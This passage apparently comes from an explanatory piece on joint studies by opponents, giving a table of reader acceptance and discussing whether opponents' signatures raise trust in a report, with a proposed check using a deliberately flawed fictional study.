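| Result | 18% | 30% | 36% | 6 points (1 to 11) |
| Policy | 40% | 40% | 41% | 1 point (−4 to 6) |

The ordinary summary raised acceptance of the result by 12 points and the joint summary by 18, so in this example the opponents' signatures made the report 50% more persuasive. The interval is wide enough that the true gain could be trivial. The comparison also tests only how readers respond to the signatures, because both groups read about the same study. To learn whether joint studies persuade people because the research is better, researchers would have to compare reports of several joint studies with reports of several ordinary ones on the same questions.

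Higher acceptance is good only if the study deserves it. SIPS raises the possibility that signs of openness make misinformation look trustworthy, and opponents' signatures could do the same for a bad study. To check, the team can give two more groups a fictional study with an obvious flaw, such as a comparison group recruited a month later, and tell them afterwards that it was invented. If the signatures also raise acceptance of that study by 6 points, readers are responding to the signatures rather than the study's quality.
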